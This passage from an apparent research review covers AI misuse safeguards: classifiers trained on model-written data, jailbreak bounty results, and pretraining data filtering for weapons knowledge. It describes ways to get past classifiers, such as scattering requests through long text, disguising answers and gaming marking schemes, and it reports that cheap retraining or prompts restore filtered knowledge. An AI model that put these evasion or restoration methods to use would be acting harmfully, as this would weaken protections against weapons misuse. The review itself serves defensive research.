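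The labels were also noisy. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to the examples in the prompt. When annotators checked a sample, they judged only 67.7% of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, and only 40.3% of those written with ALICE. A developer who uses a safeguard model this way should therefore have people or another model check the output.

GPT-3 may not have needed much toxic text in its training data, because the prompt supplied the tone and the stereotypes and GPT-3 only had to continue the pattern. A filtered model might do this too, since toxicity filters only partly suppress a model's toxic writing, but a model trained to refuse would be much less useful.

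### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used model-written data on a much larger scale to train classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. An attacker with no expertise would probably need a universal jailbreak, because making a weapon takes many steps and they would have to ask many questions.

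They built the classifiers as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed kinds include explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A helpful-only model wrote questions covering every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals, since even helpful-only models sometimes refuse.
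3. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to check prompts and another to check answers, and added ordinary conversations to the training data to reduce false alarms. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.
5. They tested the system with human red-teamers and automated attacks, and set the classifiers' thresholds to limit refusals of ordinary requests.

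Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce reference answers for evaluation, but they do not name the helpful-only model that generated the training data. Readers cannot tell from the label "helpful-only" whether these models' pretraining data included weapons material.

The first test was a bounty programme with prizes of up to $15,000. Around 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

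A second version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. Sharma and colleagues gave it a longer list of allowed content, more training data and a smaller underlying model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

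The classifiers also reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, 14% against a model trained to refuse, and 0.5% with both classifiers in place. The 16% is low for a model with no safeguards, probably because red-teamers had altered their questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

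Including examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, because they taught the classifier to distinguish allowed content from prohibited content, which made a stricter threshold possible at the same rate of false alarms. A filtered model could write many of these examples, such as explanations of how soap works, but it would be less suitable for writing the harmful chemistry answers. A model that refuses harmful requests would also struggle with the part of the allowed list that covers harmful requests outside chemistry, such as phishing scams, which the chemical-weapons classifier is supposed to ignore.

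The classifiers were least accurate on advanced chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a very difficult science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer false flags at the same level of robustness, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that small classifiers don't understand enough chemistry for the task. If so, a classifier built on a model without chemical-weapons knowledge would probably flag more legitimate research. This is only indirect evidence for the two-tier strategy, because the experiment varied the size of the classifier and not what it had learned.

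### The second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. A classifier that checks only the answer can miss one disguised this way.

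Their replacement, the exchange classifier, reads the question and the answer together. This made the system more robust, but it needed about 50% more compute than the first generation. The researchers then tried screening all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and using a better one to check only what the first flagged. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe on the activations of the model that answers the user. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

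The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
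| Two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the last figure depends on a single discovered vulnerability. At the first generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have uncovered about four. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

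Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic training data as Sharma and colleagues, so they still needed a model that would write it. A large in-house model was less important as a source of labels. They trained an earlier version of the probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, with scores from a classifier built on the same model, but labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. The probe takes almost no compute to run and was nearly as robust as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Some of the best safeguards may therefore come from the model that answers the user, if it represents harm well enough.

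### Red-team prompts and reference answers

Sharma and colleagues also used a helpful-only model to write attacks. They gave it descriptions of known techniques, and it produced new examples, including long ones and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These attacks improved the prototype classifiers. But they left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too similar to the prohibited content, which made the labels unreliable.

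They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model before training on that attack. The helpful-only model must know the subject as well as be willing to answer. A model that had never learned the subject would give a poor answer even to an effective attack, and the developer would discard the attack as a failure.

Sharma and colleagues also used the helpful-only model to define success in these tests. They collected its answers to each dangerous question and turned the points the answers had in common into a marking scheme. Another model then marked each red-teamer's result against the scheme. In the bounty programme, an answer counted as a jailbreak only if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

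A reference of this kind is necessary because an attack that gets past the safeguards can also make the model much less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that fool the classifier by disguising the question and the answer. On harmless GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

Sharma and colleagues also used the reference answers to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone attempting a long technical process. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and 50% of the time with one half as detailed. Based on their best red-teamer, an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

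$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of success over 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, with the helpful-only model, and $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%, with the guarded one. Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake by asking again, so the true benefit of the safeguards is probably much smaller.

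The choice of reference answers matters more when the release model is filtered. If a developer compares jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only version of the same filtered model, the reference answers may be vague or mistaken. A jailbroken answer with half the detail of such a reference is not dangerous, and jailbroken answers might earn marks for errors that both models share. A helpful-only model trained on unfiltered data gives a more meaningful standard. Human experts could also write the marking scheme, but this would be slow for thousands of questions.

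The same distinction applies to dangerous-capability tests, which try to establish the most a model could do for an attacker. A helpful-only version of the release model gives an upper bound on what it could do for someone who gets past its refusals. An unfiltered model of the same size shows roughly what the release model might do if someone also restored the missing knowledge. The unfiltered model can also serve as a control, since comparing it with the release model shows how much the filter removed.

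Reference answers have weaknesses too. The most successful red-teamers in the bounty programme mostly exploited the marking. They asked for very long answers that happened to include many of the expected points, or they turned the question into a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues found that the marking schemes sometimes failed to distinguish general information from instructions someone could use.

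### Building the filter

To decide what to remove from the release model's training data, a developer also needs a model that recognises harmful text. Anthropic used such models to make its filter for weapons material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of building the filter. One used a "canary model" fine-tuned on harmful documents. If the canary model predicted a document much better than an ordinary base model did, the document probably resembled the harmful ones.

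This canary is a small-scale safeguard model, but it was not the best method. To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues had a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful documents and the ordinary version write harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was best at telling them apart, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

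The ranking changed on real pretraining data. Adding the larger model as a second check made the filter worse, perhaps because real web documents differ from the model-written ones in the test. This is another reason to be careful with synthetic data, because a classifier that does very well on text from one model may do less well on text from people.

Building the filter does not require a second model for every release. The developer has to run the filter before training the release model, so it has to build the filter with a model that already exists. That can be an older model, and the developer can reuse the resulting classifier for later releases.

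### Good classifiers from an open-weight model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models provide some evidence that an in-house model is not essential. OpenAI released them in October 2025 as fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They take a written policy and the text to be checked as input, reason about how the policy applies and output a verdict. A website can therefore change its rules without training a new classifier.

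OpenAI first developed this approach for an in-house tool, the Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant conversations, and the Safety Reasoner reviews them. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

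OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with each other, with plain gpt-oss and with gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. In the internal test, each model applied several policies at once and scored a point only if it got every label right. The 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot, are public.

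| Model | Internal test (accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The in-house model scored about six points higher than the best open model on the hardest test, at most two points higher on ToxicChat, and no higher on the 2022 set. Training for the task made a larger difference. It raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score on the internal test by almost 14 points and put both open models ahead of gpt-5-thinking. The 120-billion-parameter version's larger size added less than three points.

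This does not prove that a model trained on filtered data makes as good a classifier as an unfiltered one. The filtering of gpt-oss's pretraining data appears to have been aimed mainly at weapons knowledge, though the guard models' technical report does not describe it. Such a filter leaves in most hateful, sexual and threatening text, so the guard models could still learn about these harms from pretraining data. Their good scores on general moderation are therefore little evidence of how they would perform if a developer removed that text too.

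OpenAI's published scores combine all the policies, so they don't show how well the guard models handle weapons, where filtering would matter most. The company added no biological or cybersecurity data when it fine-tuned these models, so their knowledge of those subjects comes only from gpt-oss. A separate score for biology policies might have shown whether this was a handicap. The Safety Reasoner's lead on the internal test could come from knowledge that gpt-oss lacks, but it could equally come from a stronger base model or better training.

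OpenAI also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Results from much smaller classifiers are consistent with this. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter classifier that averaged an F1 score of 82.9% on public benchmarks. Na also used the same data to train a model that reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning did not improve accuracy, and leaving it out reduced the compute needed about a hundredfold. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. They may also be too easy for specialist knowledge to help.

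### Knowledge, willingness and size

An in-house model can be better for safety work because its pretraining data was unfiltered, because it does not refuse, or because it is larger than the alternatives. People often treat these advantages as one, but they have different costs. A developer can get a willing model by changing the post-training of a model it already has, whereas unfiltered knowledge may require a second training run. Few of the experiments vary one property while keeping the others fixed. These come closest:

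| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT and BERT | Abusive Reddit posts in pretraining | HateBERT up to 4 points better within a dataset, but sometimes worse across datasets |
| Three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the base of a classifier | Post-training: none, refusal training or helpful-only training | The version with no post-training was best |
| Classifiers built on Claude models of five sizes | Size | Larger classifiers were more robust |
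| gpt-oss-safeguard at 120 and 20 billion parameters | Size | The larger model led by 2.7 points on the internal test, with no gain on the public ones |

Sharma and colleagues compared the three Haiku versions using the same classifier training data for each. They suggest that refusal training teaches a model a notion of harm that may conflict with the rules the classifier is supposed to apply. For example, a model might learn to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules cover only chemical weapons. Helpful-only training also made the classifiers worse, so willingness to produce harmful content seems to help a model write harmful examples but not classify them.

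The evidence suggests that a classifier's size matters more on harder tasks. The Claude classifiers tested against deliberate attacks on a technical subject improved consistently with size, while small classifiers already do well on ordinary moderation benchmarks. Larger models also tend to know more, so part of the benefit of size may come from that knowledge.

Unfiltered pretraining has the least direct evidence behind it. HateBERT supports it for abusive language, but the new text was also more informal, which complicates the result. For weapons, none of these experiments compared a safeguard built on a filtered model with one built on an unfiltered model of the same size. Constitutional Classifiers shows that a willing and knowledgeable model can produce excellent training data, but we can't tell from the results how much of that knowledge came from the documents that a filter would remove.

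A developer may also be able to supply the knowledge more cheaply by making a helpful-only version of the release model, giving it the removed documents in a prompt and having it write the training data. This could work because filtered models can still use dangerous information in a prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues got convincing toxic text from GPT-3 by putting examples in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues built a second version of their canary by prompting a helpful-only model with harmful documents. The method would probably work better for toxic statements than for detailed answers about weapons, which may require more knowledge of a field than fits in a prompt.

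## How much dangerous ability does filtering keep out of a released model?

Filtering reduces a model's knowledge of the removed subject, usually with little loss of other abilities. In the study most favourable to filtering, a filtered model did no better than guessing on one test of dangerous biology. But anyone who can train the model further can restore at least some of the knowledge, often cheaply, and a filtered model can still use facts that appear in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how much protection remains, and one of that study's two lead authors has become more sceptical since publishing it.

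### Filtering out biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of filtering for weapons knowledge. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pick out terms from about 15,000 papers on biology relevant to weapons. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless.

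The classifier was meant to keep some of those harmless documents from being removed. The researchers built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text, on about 198,000 documents. Some were scientific papers that experts had labelled. Because dangerous knowledge might also appear in other kinds of text, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label ordinary web pages and a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

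They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on slightly more repeated text to replace what the filter removed. Since the models were otherwise identical, any difference between them should come from the filtering.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, called cloze, the model rates each answer separately instead of being given all four together. They also ran four general tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

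| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
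| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze test, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the best filtered model scored nine points above chance, half the unfiltered model's 18. Some of those nine points may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their models learned such tricks, because one of their attacks raised multiple-choice scores without raising cloze scores.

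In a failed experiment, the researchers wrote false versions of the biology papers and added them to the annealing data. They expected the models to become even more ignorant, but scores on the biology questions often went up. False papers can't teach correct facts, so the researchers think the models became more familiar with biology as a topic and got better at exploiting clues in the questions. If so, that is another reason to treat the cloze scores as the better measure of what the models knew.

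Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Using the blocklist alone throughout lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the best combination left it almost unchanged. This is a little surprising, given that the blocklist removed more than 8% of all documents. O'Brien and colleagues say in their summary that the work persuaded them that removing too little text is a more common problem than removing too much.

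These results concern knowledge. The same researchers also tested toxic and generally harmful behaviour, using the models that Maini and colleagues had released with *Safety Pretraining*. They found that the filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic's result is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94 in their comparison of filters to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

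At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction. The drop is 2.9 percentage points, which is only about 9% of the original score, but a model that knows nothing would still get 25% by guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the accuracy above 25%:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

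The filtered model lost about one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the chance score is a sensible way to measure the effect, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

By the same calculation, the best multiple-choice result in *Deep Ignorance* is a 50% reduction. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questions, filters and models. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology. A stricter threshold would have removed more.

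A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge for the filter to remove. It scored 33.7%, less than nine points above guessing. The experiment shows that a developer can reduce this kind of knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but not whether the same filter would make a capable model safe.

### Filtering tokens, and the 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford got much larger effects by filtering individual tokens. They filtered out medical content rather than weapons content because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any real dangerous ability.

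The researchers first labelled the tokens to filter using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine in an existing Google model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens with some medical activation, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels to filter the pretraining text.

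The researchers varied the strictness of token filtering and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters. Token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, while doing less harm to its predictions of biology text.

To measure how much medical ability the models had lost, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. The slowdown is

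$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute that went into the filtered model, $L$ is that model's loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)$ is the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was around 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

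These figures may be easier to understand as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown then means the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters, a third the size of the smallest model in the study.

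The filtered models also did badly on more practical tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, they scored close to chance, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed. Token-filtered models sometimes gave fluent but completely wrong answers to health questions, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text.

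The slowdown also grew with model size, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective with scale. Other researchers found the same trend. For example, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM experiments with removable modules, reports that the gap between having a module on and off widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

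This is encouraging, but the slowdown only measures the filtered model relative to an unfiltered one. It grows when extra compute improves the filtered model's medical predictions more slowly than the unfiltered model's, even though both are improving. Whether a release is dangerous depends on what the filtered model can do, and a large filtered model may be better at a filtered subject than a small unfiltered one.

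### How quickly further training restores the knowledge

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to put the knowledge back, because someone who has downloaded the model can train it directly on medical text, which is far quicker.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands retraining by training their filtered models on 24,453 papers about biology relevant to weapons. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained below the original unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, recovered their biology knowledge much sooner. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was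 enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Filtering therefore protects much better than circuit breaking when people retrain a model for an innocent purpose or have no dangerous text to train it on.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a post-training unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of a subject. They measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered one. Models made with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, those made with loss masking needed three times as much, and those made with token removal needed 13 times as much. By this measure, the common method of removing whole documents was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning.

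Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the experiment with their own models and reported how much text the models needed. A document-filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model's loss. A token-filtered one needed 230,000. Pretraining had used roughly 20 billion tokens.

This experiment and *Deep Ignorance* set different targets, which helps explain why 100,000 tokens were enough here when 305 million weren't enough there. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can probably get better at that by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer specific questions. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also small, so they were easier to catch up with.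 The token counts are useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to how long it would take to restore a useful level of expertise.

Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to improve on filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In a billion-parameter model, this raised the amount of text an attacker needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, with little loss of general ability. However, 2.1 million tokens is still a tiny amount of training.

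The computing for these attacks is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full run of the attack in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented hardware. They treat this as the cost of reversing the filter, which slightly overstates the result, because the filtered models had not fully caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of the run. But O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run thousands.

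They think data is more likely to hold an attacker back. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This is reasonable, but the comparison probably overstates the cost, because an attacker wouldn't need to write test questions, and the biology papers in the dataset came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The expensive part would be choosing the right papers, or finding knowledge that nobody has published.

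### When the missing facts are in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the filtered information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

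Circuit breaking helped here because it stopped the models from using the abstracts properly. But when the researchers first trained a model on the biology papers and then gave it the abstracts, none of the defences worked, not even filtering and circuit breaking together.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues did not consider it a serious problem that an attacker could give a filtered model a search tool. They argued in a footnote that if the tool can find the dangerous document, the attacker can read it directly, so the model adds little beyond what the tool provides.

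O'Brien no longer accepts that argument. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that he had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock now help him enormously. Someone who already has the right biology papers could likewise get a lot of help from an agent that reads them, plans the work and finds the mistakes.

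He concludes that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model but is not enough to make an open-weight model safe. Developers would also have to stop the model from reasoning about dangerous material that a user supplies, and nobody knows how to do that in a way that survives further training. When he wrote, developers had begun to advertise filtering as a safety measure, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

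O'Brien's argument seems very strong for hacking, because an agent can do the whole job on a computer, from reading about a vulnerability to exploiting it. It is somewhat weaker for biology and chemistry, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. Even there, good advice on a failed experiment may help more than the facts in any single paper. When OpenAI researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it to browse the web, because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

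### Can a capable model work out what was removed?

Soon after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, some readers objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. A model that has never read about bombs but understands chemistry and physics might still explain how to release a lot of energy very quickly, if someone asks in those terms. Humans invented these weapons from more general knowledge, so in principle a sufficiently capable model could do the same. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general knowledge or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful.

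Models sometimes learn things that their developers thought they had excluded. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. The filter had let through small amounts of unwanted material, a problem that token filtering could partly fix. It would be harder to fix a model that combines harmless facts into a dangerous conclusion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered information in their training data, and lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that has passed a filter.

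The experiments so far give little sign that models reconstruct what was filtered out. If larger models were doing this, we might expect filtering to become less effective as models grow, but it has become more effective. However, the largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured recall or the prediction of text. None of them gave a strong reasoning model plenty of time to work towards a dangerous answer from first principles. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from a few examples that slip through the filter or appear in a prompt.

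Language models now do original research in some fields. This makes much weaker a 2025 argument that models would be bad at reconstructing filtered knowledge because they were bad at coming up with anything new.

A model cannot recover some of the filtered-out knowledge by reasoning alone. The result of a particular experiment on a virus depends on facts about the virus that nobody can deduce from a textbook, and the same is true of much practical laboratory knowledge. Models reconstructing missing knowledge is therefore probably a greater threat in hacking, where a model can reason about code and test its ideas immediately. Chemistry may fall in between, since general principles explain many reactions but not all the practical details of carrying them out. These are guesses, and checking them would take experiments with much larger filtered models.

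Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of GRAM that some dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or removable modules to separate cleanly.

### Less favourable results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI got a more discouraging result with a much more capable model. When it trained gpt-oss, it reused a filter for weapons material from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. To measure the cut's effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose training data had not been reduced this way. They trained both models not to refuse and gave them the same biology tests.

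The researchers expected o4-mini to do better than gpt-oss, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had produced no "easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might not gain much by adding the biology data back if halving it had so little effect.

O'Brien has said that this sort of result is hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's, and has called for more open research to explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI tested halving the amount of text on a subject rather than removing it, and a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. The comparison wasn't designed to test the separate weapons filter, so it provides little evidence about it. The two models also differed in other ways, and some of the tests measured broad skills, such as correcting laboratory protocols, that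 a model could learn from ordinary biology texts. The result is good evidence that mild reductions don't work, but weak evidence against thorough filtering.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, and Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, has explained why. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thinks an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

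O'Brien welcomed this account but wanted more detail before drawing conclusions from it. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, how much related harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks. He also asked whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the text it removed. In his own work, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

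Without answers, it's hard to say how far Wei's account contradicts *Deep Ignorance*, and the two may be consistent. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can remove most of the knowledge a small model needs to answer a particular set of questions. Wei was asking whether filtering could stop a leading model with access to tools from helping someone build a weapon, which is much harder.

### What medicine, multiple choice and small models leave untested

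The case for filtering rests mostly on proxies for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine. Medicine is relatively easy to recognise and remove because it is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Weapons knowledge is narrower and more closely mixed with legitimate science, so a filter that works well for all of medicine may not work for a few dangerous topics within virology. Wei's account suggests that narrow filtering is the difficult part.

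Multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model remembers facts, but someone trying to make a weapon would need help with planning, adapting a procedure and working out what went wrong. A model that scores 25% on factual questions would probably be worse at these tasks too, but nobody has measured how much worse. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could not have taken a test of these skills because they were base models without full assistant training.

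The experiments also could not show a filter making a dangerous model safe, because the models were small. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the original biology questions, and neither it nor Anthropic's unfiltered model was likely to be of much use to an attacker.

Maiwald and colleagues came closer to testing a real dual-use ability. They worked with protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models could predict the effects of mutations. This ability is useful for designing vaccines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

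Performance here is the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally. This supports the finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models.

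However, the protection was uneven. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the largest model's correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the influenza family. A developer looking at the average might think the filter had worked, even though it hardly changed the model's performance on one of the families most relevant to a pandemic.

The researchers also undid the filter's effect on the largest model with between $47 and $79 of computing. Training it on the removed proteins restored its ability to predict viral sequences. Larger models cost more to restore and needed more training as a share of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that larger language models needed a smaller share. Getting the data would not be hard either, because these protein sequences come from a public database.

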